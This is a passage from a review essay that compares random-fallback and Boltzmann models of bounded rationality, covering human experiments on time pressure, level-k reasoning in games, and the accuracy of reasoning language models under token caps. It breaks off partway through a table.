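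*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that the model does not capture bounded rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to estimate the value of its actions perfectly. For example, to choose a slightly worse option exactly 27% of the time, it has to know exactly how much worse that option is. The accept-or-reject procedure partly avoids this problem, since the agent needs only the target U* and the values of the options it draws. But Ortega and colleagues assume that evaluating any option takes the same number of steps. This assumption fails for the last digit of the ten-thousandth prime, because checking a proposed answer takes about as long as finding the answer.

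### Stakes, steps and the spread of mistakes

The two models differ in what causes errors and in which wrong options an agent picks. Suppose each question on a test has four options, worth 5, 4, 2 and 0 units. The number of steps needed to solve a question is spread evenly up to 10,000. A random-answer agent has a budget of 6,000 steps per question, so it solves 60% of them and guesses on the rest. A Boltzmann agent takes the same test with a sensitivity of 1. Both choose the best option 70% of the time.

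| Test | Agent | Best option | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random-answer | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Original | Boltzmann | 70% | 26% | 3% | under 1% |
| Values tripled | Random-answer | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Values tripled | Boltzmann | 95% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Steps doubled | Random-answer | 47.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Steps doubled | Boltzmann | 70% | 26% | 3% | under 1% |

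Higher stakes make only the Boltzmann agent more accurate, and longer computations make only the random-answer agent less accurate. The Boltzmann agent also loses less per mistake on average, because it picks the second-best option about 55 times as often as the worst, whereas the random-answer agent picks the two equally often. On the original test, the Boltzmann agent earns an average of 4.6 units per question and the random-answer agent earns 4.1.

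The first two differences become less clear if a modeller lets the parameters vary. An agent may think longer when more is at stake, so that its budget B rises with the values. Jacob and colleagues mention that some Boltzmann models also let β depend on the situation, so a modeller could use a lower β for harder questions. When the parameters vary like this, the spread of mistakes is a better way to tell the two models apart.

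But this test works only if the wrong options differ in value. If the right answer is worth 1 and three wrong answers are worth 0, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1.95 picks the right answer 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, the same rates as the random-answer agent. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would then have to repeat individual questions, since only the random-answer agent gets some of them right every time.

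### Inferring budgets and goals together

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the Boltzmann model with an agent in a maze. When a blue star and an orange star are both easy to reach, the agent goes to the orange one. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before but is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. The Boltzmann model cannot account for the change, because the values of the two routes are the same in both mazes. An agent that can look only a few moves ahead would behave this way.

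Their alternative, the latent inference budget model, gives each agent i a probability p_i(b) of having budget b at any given step. If R stands for the agent's rewards, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = Σ_b p_i(b) · π(a | s, R, b),

where π is what a search with budget b would do. The modeller looks for the rewards and the budget probabilities that together make the recorded actions most likely. Different situations help to separate the two. If an agent ignores a star only when it is hard to find, a small budget is the better explanation, and if it ignores the star even when it is one move away, it probably doesn't want it.

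Trying every possible budget could take a long time, but an anytime algorithm avoids this. To consider budgets from 1 to 20, the modeller runs the search once to depth 20 and notes what the agent would have done at each depth.

The first test used mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. Jacob and colleagues simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. Each agent rated the positions it could reach, using a formula based on the distances and rewards of the exits. The researchers then tried to predict each agent's next move in new positions.

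| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Fixed depth of 0 | 5% |
| Fixed depth of 20 | 16% |
| Boltzmann, fitted sensitivity | 20% |
| Latent budget | 44% |

The latent budget model also recovered the five depths almost perfectly, whereas the fitted Boltzmann sensitivities did not differ significantly between the agents. However, the simulated agents followed the latent budget model's assumptions, so the result shows only that the method can recover budgets when those assumptions are true. The competing models were also weak baselines, since each was right less often than a uniform guess among the four possible moves, which would be right 25% of the time.

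The other two tests used human data. One used a colour game, in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. The data cover 46,994 rounds in 948 games. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with a budget of zero uses a colour's ordinary name, and a speaker with a budget of one avoids names that would also fit another of the three colours.

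The budgets hardly improved predictions of which colour the speaker meant. With separate budgets for six levels of player skill, the model was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. With separate budgets for easy, medium and hard rounds, the figures were 82.7% and 83.5%. The budgets were more informative than the sensitivities. In the model, only speakers in the hardest rounds reasoned about the listener, and the weakest players were entirely literal while stronger ones were a mixture.

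For chess, Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about six million moves from online games, then used a smaller set with known player ratings and time limits to fit budgets, defined as the number of positions a player examined. The network alone predicted 42.1% of moves, and a search with a fixed budget of 100 predicted 43.6%. Fitting budgets to the players' ratings raised accuracy to 44.2%, compared with 43.8% for an established chess model that instead varies how closely the search follows the moves people usually play. The difference between these two models is about 50 moves in a test set of 12,040. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as expected if they measure thinking.

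These results support explicit budgets but not random fallbacks. When the maze agent reaches its search limit, it relies on an estimate of how good each position is. The speaker falls back on the ordinary name of the colour, and the chess player falls back on moves that people usually make in similar positions. Without search, the network that supplies those moves was right about 42% of the time, whereas a uniform draw from the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position would be right only a few per cent of the time.

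The results also do not rule out noisy choice. The maze agent applies a Boltzmann rule, with fixed sensitivity, to the estimates from its search, so its errors come from both limited search and noise.

### Deciding from a few samples

Sampling connects computational budgets with noise more directly. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. The driver knows a lot about traffic but cannot weigh every possibility, so they imagine a few traffic patterns, sampled in proportion to their probability, and take the route that is faster in most of them.

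Suppose a full calculation would give a 70% chance that the bridge is faster. A driver who imagines one traffic pattern chooses the bridge 70% of the time and picks the faster route with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

| Samples | Chooses the bridge | Chooses the faster route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin flip) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

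The first sample adds eight percentage points, and the next four together add only about five and a half. Measuring the probability itself accurately would take far more samples. Vul and colleagues cite Bernoulli's estimate that "moral certainty" about it requires more than 25,000.

Some evidence suggests that people decide this way. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues review, participants heard that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and guessed its total baking time. The median guess was close to the best prediction from real baking times. Individual guesses varied about as much as the real times do, as if each person had based their guess on one or a few imagined cakes.

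If thinking takes time, the best number of samples can be zero. Suppose a person has 100 seconds, each choice takes one second, and each correct choice earns $1. A person who guesses at random makes 100 choices and earns $50 on average. If each sample also takes a second, taking one sample per choice leaves time for only 50 choices, so they would earn $50 even if every choice were correct. With the driver's 58% accuracy, they would earn $29 on average. Guessing at random is then the best policy, but the person guesses by choice, not because they have run out of steps.

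This result depends on there being no penalty for mistakes. If each wrong choice loses $1, random guessing earns nothing on average, while one sample per choice earns $8. Without the penalty, the driver would benefit from taking a first sample only if carrying out a choice took more than 6.25 times as long as drawing a sample.

The number of samples need not be fixed in advance. Vul and colleagues also consider an agent that continues until one option leads by T samples. If each sample favours the first option with probability p, the agent chooses that option with probability

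q = p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T).

Since p^T equals exp(T · log p), this is exactly the Boltzmann formula for two options with values log p and log(1 − p) and a sensitivity of T. With p = 0.7, a required lead of 1 takes one sample and gives q = 70%. A lead of 2 takes 3.4 samples on average and gives 84%, and a lead of 3 takes 6.4 and gives 93%. The agent's choices then look noisy to an observer but result from a short computation, and the sensitivity is the lead in evidence the agent required before it stopped.

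Unlike the random-answer agent, this one becomes more accurate with its very first sample.

### Choosing how many samples to draw

In *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, Icard (2014) tested whether an agent should use the same number of samples for every decision. He simulated random decision problems with values between 0 and 100, in which a sample cost 1.5 units on average, though the cost varied widely. Seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples, between one and nine. An eighth chose the number from a simple table, drawing 15 samples if they cost less than 0.5 units each and only one if they cost more than 2.5.

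| Agent | Average result |
|---|---|
| Always 1 sample | 65.6 |
| Always 2 or 3 samples | 67.4 |
| Always 9 samples | 61.1 |
| Chooses the number | 68.5 |

The eighth agent came first even though Icard penalised it as much for consulting the table as for drawing an extra sample. Without that penalty it averaged 70.6, so it would still have won narrowly with a penalty of 3 units per consultation. A fixed step budget is therefore a poor design for an agent that faces varied problems and can tell with little computation which ones are worth more thought.

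Icard also points out that Vul and colleagues compared sampling agents only with one another. In a separate simulation, where agents had to predict a hidden feature of an object, he included a much simpler agent. It gave the most frequent answer if it had seen such objects before, and otherwise guessed at random. After three examples, it was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 57.3% for an agent that based its predictions on a single sampled way of grouping the objects. After 30 examples of objects with the same number of features, the simpler agent was right 65.4% of the time and the single-sample agent 62.5%. By then the simpler agent rarely had to guess, so guessing at random did little harm.

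### What an observer gets wrong

An observer who wants to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour has to decide which actions were mistakes. Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximise U but unexpectedly runs out of resources and has to commit to a worse option. To an outsider, the agent may seem to have deliberately pursued a different goal.

In the four-option test, an observer who applies the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to the random-answer agent sees choice frequencies of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and concludes that all three inferior options are 1.9 units worse than the best. The true gaps are 1, 3 and 5. When the questions take twice as many steps, the inferred gap falls to 1.0, so the observer concludes that the agent cares roughly half as much as before, although its values have not changed. Conversely, an observer who applies the random-answer model to the Boltzmann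 agent will mistakenly conclude that tripling the values increased the share of questions it finished from 60% to 94%.

More data of the same kind may not correct such errors. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), many combinations of goals and decision procedures usually fit the same behaviour, and preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify the right one. In the extreme case, an agent that maximises its reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward. One remedy is to study the agent first on tasks where its goals are known. For example, earlier researchers estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle.

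*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compares a Boltzmann observer with one that expects limited planning. The second observer assumes that an agent draws a random search budget, explores that many states, follows the partial plan it has found and then plans again. Such an agent can waste its only key on the nearest door and never reach the gem it wanted. Because the agent acts on a partial plan when its budget runs out, this model also belongs with those in which agents return their best result so far.

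In one maze, the agent collected a key, which made the yellow gem look like its goal, and then turned back for a second key that it needed for the blue gem. The planning observer switched its inference to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann observer still favoured the yellow one because its model treats undoing a step as a fairly likely random error. Eight people who watched the same agent made inferences much closer to the planning observer's. Over ten such episodes, the correlation with human inferences was 0.89 for the planning observer and 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer. This was a small pilot study, and agreement with people does not prove that an inference is correct.

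The results on accuracy were mixed. In the gem mazes, the planning observer ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the agent's actions, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann observer. After three quarters of the actions, the planning observer was still at 74% and the Boltzmann observer had reached 80%. But the Boltzmann observer had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers prepared it with the agents' full routes, and a version without that help never did better than chance. Some of the routes came from the planning observer's own model of behaviour. However, it was also right 79% of the time at the three-quarter point on routes that five people had taken, so its accuracy did not depend entirely on agents built to match it.

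Later models of this kind combine a budget with noise. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) infers goals by assuming that an agent searches up to a fixed budget and then chooses an action by a Boltzmann rule over estimated costs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also uses a Boltzmann rule over estimated costs, and allows agents to have mistaken beliefs about their surroundings.

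The Boltzmann assumption also helps an observer by making mistakes informative. If an agent chooses the second-best option far more often than the third, the observer can infer how much it prefers one to the other. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves limits on the error of such inferences for a learner that follows the Boltzmann model. It also shows that an observer who assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choices eventually vanishes can infer nothing general about its preferences beyond its favourite action in each situation. A random-answer agent's mistakes are just as uninformative, because it guesses uniformly whatever the wrong options are worth.

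The same assumption matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the standard Boltzmann model treats people's errors as random noise, although some come from systematic biases. It proposes adjusting β so that less reliable comparisons count for less. Unfinished thinking would distort the results in another way. Suppose people run out of time on 40% of comparisons, regardless of the outputs, and flip a coin, but choose the better output whenever they finish. They will choose the better output 80% of the time, and a Boltzmann observer with β = 1 will infer a quality gap of 1.4 units for every pair, however large or small the true difference is.

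## What people do when time or depth of reasoning runs out

People who flip a coin whenever they run out of time would fit the random-answer model exactly. Psychologists have studied whether people do this since the 1960s, mostly using decisions that take less than a second, such as whether a string of letters is a word. Economists have studied people who have plenty of time but take only a few steps of reasoning about what others will do.

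### Guesses made without thinking

People make more mistakes when they hurry. Ollman (1966), in *Fast guesses in choice reaction time*, proposed an explanation now called the fast-guess model. In this model, a person decides before each trial either to process the stimulus fully or to press a key at random as soon as it appears. Someone in a hurry guesses on more trials but takes just as long to answer on the others.

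With two options, random guesses are right half the time, so they add equally to the correct and the wrong responses. One can therefore cancel them out. Let c and e be the shares of correct and wrong responses, and T_c and T_e their average times. If full answers take equally long whether they are right or wrong, then

average time of a full answer = (c · T_c − e · T_e) / (c − e).

Suppose a full answer takes 400 milliseconds and is always correct, while a guess takes 200. A person who guesses on 40% of trials is right 80% of the time and averages 320 milliseconds. If they guess on 80% of trials, they are right 60% of the time and average 240 milliseconds. The formula gives 400 milliseconds in both cases.

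Yellott (1971), in *Correction for fast guessing and the speed-accuracy tradeoff in choice reaction time*, corrected for fast guesses in three experiments where accuracy ranged from chance to near-perfect. The estimated time for a full answer stayed virtually constant, as the fast-guess model predicts. Yellott also discussed other models that might produce the same result.

Ruthruff (1996), in *A test of the deadline model for speed-accuracy tradeoffs*, reports that people under time pressure usually make far more mistakes on hard stimuli than on easy ones. The model does not predict this, because a person who decides to guess before seeing the stimulus should lose about as much accuracy on easy stimuli as on hard ones.

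People do sometimes guess at random, though. In an experiment by Rafiei and Rahnev, participants judged the orientation of a striped patch under five levels of time pressure. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model* reanalyses their data and finds that, under the greatest time pressure, responses faster than 300 milliseconds were no better than chance. On some trials, then, participants chose not to compute at all, whereas the random-answer agent computes until its budget runs out.

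### Deadlines that people set themselves

The deadline model is closer to the random-answer model, but it limits time instead of steps. It assumes that a person tries to identify the stimulus until they finish or reach a deadline they set in advance. To hurry, they set an earlier deadline. According to Ruthruff, the early versions from the 1970s assumed, for simplicity, that people who reached the deadline guessed at random. The model explains why time pressure harms performance most on hard stimuli, which people are least likely to identify before the deadline.

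Ruthruff derived a test from response times alone. He compared easy and hard stimuli, with instructions that stressed either speed or accuracy. Let F be the share of responses that a person has given by time t in each condition. If the deadline model is true, then at every t

F(easy, speed) ≤ F(easy, accuracy) + F(hard, speed).

A quick response to an easy stimulus under time pressure must occur either because the person finished early or because an early deadline cut them off. Responses of the first kind should be at least as common when accuracy matters, because the deadline is later and cuts off fewer of them. Responses of the second kind should be at least as common with hard stimuli under the same time pressure, because people more often fail to finish those. Together, these two conditions should therefore produce at least as many quick responses as easy stimuli do under time pressure.

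Ruthruff illustrates a violation of the inequality with invented data in which 60% of responses to easy stimuli under time pressure take less than 350 milliseconds, but hardly any responses in the other two conditions are that fast. Real participants' responses also clearly violated the inequality, both when they compared the brightness of two stimuli and when they judged whether letter strings were words. This result rules out the fast-guess model. It also rules out the deadline model, even if people make an informed guess at the deadline, because the inequality does not depend on accuracy.

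The data are compatible with models in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, and lower the threshold when they need to be quick. In these models, a person who hurries still reaches a threshold before answering, so an experimenter has to interrupt people to find out what they do when they are stopped early.

### Interrupted answers without the finished ones

In the response-signal method, participants must answer as soon as they get a tone or other cue. The experimenter varies when the cue comes and measures accuracy at each delay. Accuracy usually rises smoothly with the delay, but averaging sudden jumps that happen at different moments can also produce a smooth curve, as in the ten-problem example at the start. Some participants will already have finished when the cue comes, and their answers raise the average.

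Meyer, Irwin and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action*, developed a technique called speed-accuracy decomposition to separate guesses from answers produced by completed computation. *Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) describes an experiment that mixes regular trials, in which participants take the time they need, with signal trials, in which a signal demands an immediate answer. On signal trials, the normal computation continues after the signal alongside a guessing process, and whichever finishes first produces the answer.

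Let F(t) be the share of regular trials finished by time t, S(t) the share of signal trials answered by then, and G(t) the share of guesses that would be ready by then. A signal trial is still unanswered at time t only if neither process has finished. If their finishing times are independent,

1 − S(t) = (1 − F(t)) · (1 − G(t)).

F and S come straight from the data, so the researchers can solve for G and work out how often the normal computation wins the race. Call that share w, let a be the accuracy of the answers it produces, and let A be the overall accuracy on signal trials. The accuracy of the guesses is then

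g = (A − w · a) / (1 − w).

This is the accuracy formula of the random-answer model rearranged, with the chance level 1/k replaced by an unknown g. Suppose the normal computation finishes first on 40% of signal trials and is right on 95% of those. If overall accuracy is 68%, the guesses are right half the time, as the random-answer model predicts for two options. If overall accuracy is 77%, the guesses are right 65% of the time, so the interrupted computation has produced some useful information.

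Meyer and colleagues used two tasks with words and invented words. In the simpler one, participants saw a single string, such as MAID or BROP, and had to say whether it was a word. The signal came between 100 and 275 milliseconds after the string, on average. The estimated accuracy of the guesses rose steadily with time to nearly 85%, whereas uniform random guessing would have stayed at 50%. Accuracy on regular trials was about 95%.

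In the other task, participants saw two strings and had to say whether they were of the same kind, meaning both words, like MAID and ROCK, or both invented, like BROP and MISK. The earliest signal came after 150 milliseconds and the other four between 425 and 575. At the earliest signal, the guesses were right about 53% of the time, although they came only about 50 milliseconds before the fastest regular answers, which were highly accurate. At later signals, the guesses' accuracy rose to about 68% and levelled off, compared with about 93% on regular trials.

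Meyer and colleagues interpreted the plateau as a single intermediate state between knowing nothing and knowing the answer. They suggested that the task encouraged people to think in discrete steps, because each string was either a word or not, and each pair either matched or did not. In the single-word task, by contrast, information seemed to accumulate gradually. They had found a similar gradual rise when people judged whether sentences were true.

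### Ratcliff's alternative

Roger Ratcliff disputed this interpretation in the same year. In his diffusion model, evidence drifts noisily towards one of two boundaries, and the person decides when it reaches one. According to the *Annotated diffusion model papers list*, his 1988 paper fits the data of Meyer and colleagues and introduces "implicit boundaries" for response-signal experiments. Once the evidence reaches an implicit boundary, the decision is complete, even if the person doesn't answer until the signal.

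Meyer and colleagues acknowledge Ratcliff's finding that a diffusion process can produce an apparent plateau. To see how, suppose a person follows the earlier rule with p = 0.7, sampling until one answer leads by three pieces of evidence. If a signal interrupts them first, they choose whichever answer is ahead, or flip a coin if the two are level.

| Pieces of evidence before the signal | Decisions finished | Accuracy of finished decisions | Accuracy of unfinished decisions |
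|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | – | 70% |
| 3 | 37% | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 60% | 93% | 70% |
| 9 | 84% | 93% | 70% |

The last column is flat from the first piece of evidence, although evidence keeps arriving at the same rate. When the evidence agrees, a decision soon finishes and drops out of the unfinished group. In the decisions that remain, the lead is still small, so accuracy doesn't rise. With these settings, the figures come close to the 68% and 93% in the same-or-different task. A plateau is therefore weak evidence for an intermediate state. Meyer and colleagues replied that other aspects of their results might count against the diffusion account.

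In 2006, Ratcliff fitted models to response-signal data and ordinary response times together. In one version of his diffusion model, people whose decisions were unfinished when the signal came answered from partial evidence, while in the other they guessed. Both versions fitted the data well. They fitted better than two versions of a rival model, but not by enough to settle which model was right.

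In the example above, people who used partial evidence would be 20 percentage points more accurate on unfinished decisions than people who flipped a coin. But only 16% of decisions are unfinished after nine pieces of evidence, so overall accuracy would differ by about three points. A modeller who doesn't know the threshold or the strength of the evidence can adjust them to remove some of that difference.

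The dispute therefore doesn't settle whether people answer at random when they haven't finished deciding. Participants did better than chance overall, but this may be because many of them had already decided. Even a guessing accuracy of 85% is an average that could include random answers. Suppose that on 78% of the trials the method classes as interrupted, participants had already decided, with 95% accuracy, but hadn't yet pressed a key. If they flipped a coin on the other 22%, their average would also be 85%. The random-answer model could then be true of the decision, though not of the whole period before the key press. The dispute also leaves open whether information arrives in steps or gradually.

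Expecting an interruption may change how people decide. In the experiment in *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds*, people judged the direction of moving dots, answering when they were ready on some trials and at a set moment on others. The study found strong evidence that people's thresholds fell during a trial, so they settled for less evidence the longer they waited. The paper suggests that they were adapting to the mixture of trials. If so, people who expect an interruption try to have an answer ready, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do if one took them by surprise.

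### Anagrams and exams

On some problems, people do seem to have no partial information about the answer until they reach it. *Speed-accuracy decomposition yields a sudden insight into all-or-none information processing* (Kounios and Smith, 1995) applied the decomposition method to anagrams, where the solution often seems to come all at once, and found little or no partial information in two experiments. *Sudden Insight* (Smith and Kounios, 1996) reported the same result in two experiments and contrasted it with earlier work on other tasks, where the method had revealed partial information.

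Of the tasks described here, these anagrams fit the random-answer model best. Interrupted people had little to base an answer on, so their answers were close to guesses. This pattern matches the one-shot performance profile, whereas the single-word task looks much more like an anytime algorithm. A random fallback may therefore describe the same person well in one task and badly in another.

Exams involve longer computations. Statistical models of test-taking often treat each answer as either a regular response or a random guess. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models* argues that guesses are rarely entirely random, because test-takers use partial knowledge. A student who cannot solve a four-option question may still rule out two options. The paper distinguishes this informed guessing from rapid guessing. An average accuracy of 25% on unfinished four-option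 questions would be consistent with the random-answer model, but anyone using the model to predict exam scores would have to check that figure for each test.

### Running out of depth

People can stop reasoning early even when they have all the time they want. In a well-known game, each player picks a number between 0 and 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who expected this should pick 33. A player who expected everyone else to reason that far should pick 22, and one who took another step should pick 15. With unlimited steps, the answer is 0, the game's only equilibrium.

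Economists describe this with level-k models. A level-0 player does no strategic reasoning and, in the usual version, picks uniformly at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In a large group, where a single player hardly affects the average, a level-k player picks

50 · (2/3)^k.

Level-k reasoning is a recursion that stops after k steps, at a player who chooses at random. To find their own answer, a level-3 player works out what a level-2 player would do, which requires working out what a level-1 player would do, and so on down to level 0. But unlike the random-answer agent, the level-3 player gives the same answer every time, 14.8, because it depends only on the average of the random choices at level 0.

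In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Rosemarie Nagel (1995) ran the game with 67 people in four groups. In the first round, the average choice was 36.7 and the median was 33. Nobody picked 0, and many choices clustered near 33 and 22. In a version where the target was half the average, the first-round average was 27. The median was 17, which is between the level-1 choice of 25 and the level-2 choice of 12.5. When people played again after hearing the results, they picked lower numbers.

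The average choice in the two-thirds game was 36.7, so the target was about 24.5. A choice of 22 would have been much closer than either 33 or 0. Taking more steps of reasoning than everyone else therefore didn't help, and a player with unlimited computation would have done badly unless they also knew that the others had little.

Nagel's results are weak evidence on whether level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players would still pick 33 and level-2 players 22 if level-0 players always picked 50 by default. The choices of level-0 players themselves are more informative. About one in ten people picked a number above 67, which is higher than the target could be even if everyone picked 100. Players choosing uniformly at random would do this a third of the time, so they would have to make up about 30% of the group to account for all of these choices. People who misunderstood the rules could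 also have picked these numbers without choosing uniformly.

### Replying to a mixture of levels

A level-2 player in the model above assumes that everyone else is at level 1. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) instead let players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Each player knows the relative shares of those levels but believes that nobody else reasons as far as they do. The number of reasoning steps follows a Poisson distribution with an average of τ, and a τ of about 1.5 fitted many games.

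At τ = 1.5, there are two level-0 players for every three level-1 players, so a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to pick 33.3. That player therefore expects an average of 40, and the best reply is 26.7. The same calculation gives the choices of higher levels.

| Steps of reasoning | Share of players | Choice in level-k model | Choice in cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
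| 0 | 22% | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Further steps of reasoning change a player's choice less in the cognitive hierarchy model, because every player above level 0 expects some of the others to be at level 0. Even a player who takes ten steps picks about 22. The model predicts an average choice of about 33.5, which is fairly close to Nagel's 36.7. The assumption about level 0 matters more here than in the simpler model because it directly affects the choice of every player above that level.

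### Is level 0 random, and does anyone play it?

In these models, level 0 describes both how some people play and what level-1 players expect of others. It still describes those expectations even if no actual player is at level 0.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, had 88 people play 16 guessing games without telling them the results in between. Each player had their own range of numbers and tried to guess close to a given multiple of the other's guess. The ranges and multiples changed from game to game, so each level of reasoning led to a different sequence of guesses. In at least seven of the games, 43 people made exactly the guess that one of the researchers' rules predicted, which is very unlikely by luck because each game allowed hundreds of guesses. For 35 of them, the rule was level 1, 2 or 3 reasoning, which starts from a uniformly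 random player. These 35 played as if they were reasoning about a random opponent, though they did not play randomly themselves. Assuming an opponent who always picked the middle of their range would have led to the same guesses.

A hide-and-seek game distinguishes the possibilities better. One player hides a prize in one of four boxes, labelled A, B, A and A in that order, and the other opens one box. If level-0 players choose uniformly, every box is an equally good reply for level-1 players, so the model gives no reason to prefer any box at any level. But in experiments by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller, both hiders and seekers chose the third box most often.

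Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, explain this by assuming that level-0 players favour the boxes that stand out, which are the one with the odd label and the two at the ends. A level-1 hider expects seekers to look there and puts the prize in the third box. A level-2 seeker expects this and looks in the third box. When they fitted the model, they estimated that no players were at level 0. On this account, level-0 play is only what level-1 players assume others will do. It isn't random, and nobody falls back on it.

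Wright and Leyton-Brown (2014) tested uniform level 0 more broadly in *Level-0 Meta-Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*. They combined data from earlier experiments in which people played games once, with both players choosing at the same time. They tried replacing the uniform draw with rules that calculate level-0 choices from simple features of a game. A player can look for the action with the highest possible payoff, the best worst case, or a fair division without reasoning about what the other player will do.

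They fitted each model to part of the data and measured how well it predicted the rest. Replacing the uniform level 0 often improved the predictions greatly, and they recommended a rule that uses a weighted sum of a few such features. The improvement is strong evidence against uniform level-0 play as a general description of people, because extra weights that merely fitted noise would not improve predictions of new data.

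The new level-0 rule could have improved predictions in two ways. Some people may choose by looking for a large payoff, so the rule predicts their choices directly. Others may only expect their opponents to choose this way, in which case the rule improves the predictions for level 1 and above. A uniform draw could therefore be wrong about how people play when they do not reason strategically, about how people expect such players to choose, or both.

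## What language models do when the token budget runs out

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes one pass through the network, so a cap on tokens is a step budget that is easy to set and count. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) shows why people set such limits with an example in which two software agents were stuck in a loop of clarification requests for eleven days, which cost $47,000. All eight agent frameworks it compares can limit the number of rounds an agent runs.

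A token cap can interrupt a model in the middle of a derivation. The program running the model, rather than the model itself, controls whether it can write more, and the program's developer chooses the fallback. The program can return no answer, make the model answer from its unfinished working, or let the model finish despite the cap. None of the programs described below falls back on a uniform random draw.

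### Stopping at the cap or finishing the attempt

*Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares returning nothing with letting the model finish when the token budget runs out. It uses 120 problems from four mathematics competitions, each with 80 low-effort and 80 high-effort stored attempts by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for a total of 19,200. The study replays up to 16 of these attempts in random order, as if a controller were running them one after another under a cap on total tokens.

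Under strict stopping, the controller stops at the token cap and discards the attempt in progress. Under advisory stopping, it checks the token total only between attempts, so an attempt that passes the cap can still finish. In both cases it returns the most common answer among the finished attempts. These are the results for the high-effort attempts.

| Token cap | Accuracy, strict | Accuracy, advisory | Average tokens used, advisory |
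|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18.5% | 61.6% | 18,700 |
| 8,000 | 33.7% | 61.9% | 21,300 |
| 16,000 | 47.2% | 62.4% | 26,400 |
| 32,000 | 62.0% | 63.3% | 38,100 |

With a cap of 4,000 tokens, strict stopping left 80.5% of cases unanswered. About 95% of the answers given were correct, so the low score came almost entirely from missing answers. Advisory stopping still left 32% unanswered, because in those cases the first attempt had hit the 32,768-token limit used when generating the attempts.

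Advisory stopping used almost five times its cap of 4,000 tokens, so comparing the two rules at the same cap favours advisory stopping. But strict stopping with a cap of 16,000 used nearly as many tokens and gave the right answer only 47.2% of the time. About 62% of its tokens went into final attempts that it discarded.

Strict stopping discards unfinished work, so these results do not show how good a forced answer would have been. In about 6% of the interrupted high-effort attempts that the study could reconstruct at the 4,000-token cap, the model had already written a complete answer in the required format. The study did not grade these answers.

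Guessing at random instead of giving no answer would hardly have changed the score. Half the problems came from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If all 120 problems had answers of this kind, random guesses in the 80.5% of cases left unanswered would have added less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Forcing an answer from unfinished working

Researchers can use budget forcing to make a model answer when it reaches the token cap. For mathematics, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this by adding a marker that ends the model's thinking, followed by the words "Final Answer:". The model then continues the text.

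*ThinkBit* (2026) applies budget forcing to Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 74.2% with about 1,000 tokens of thinking, 82.4% with 4,000 and 90.0% with 16,000. Random guessing would score close to zero, because the problems are not multiple choice. However, these figures combine runs that finished thinking with runs that the program cut short, so they do not measure the accuracy of the forced answers alone. The model may also continue its working after the end-of-thinking marker unless the program limits the length of its answer.

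Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, do separate the two kinds of run. If F(b) is the share of runs that finish within b tokens, they write accuracy as

A(b) = α_c · F(b) + α_t · (1 − F(b)),

where α_c is the accuracy of finished runs and α_t that of interrupted ones. This is the accuracy formula of the random-answer model, with two measured quantities in place of 1 and 1/k.

Qwen3-8B was tested on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic word problems. Reasoning can be switched off in Qwen3 models, so the same model can also answer directly. If the token cap interrupted the reasoning before the model had marked an answer, the program took the last number in the text as the answer.

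| Token cap | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Reasoning runs finished | Accuracy of interrupted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% | 17% |
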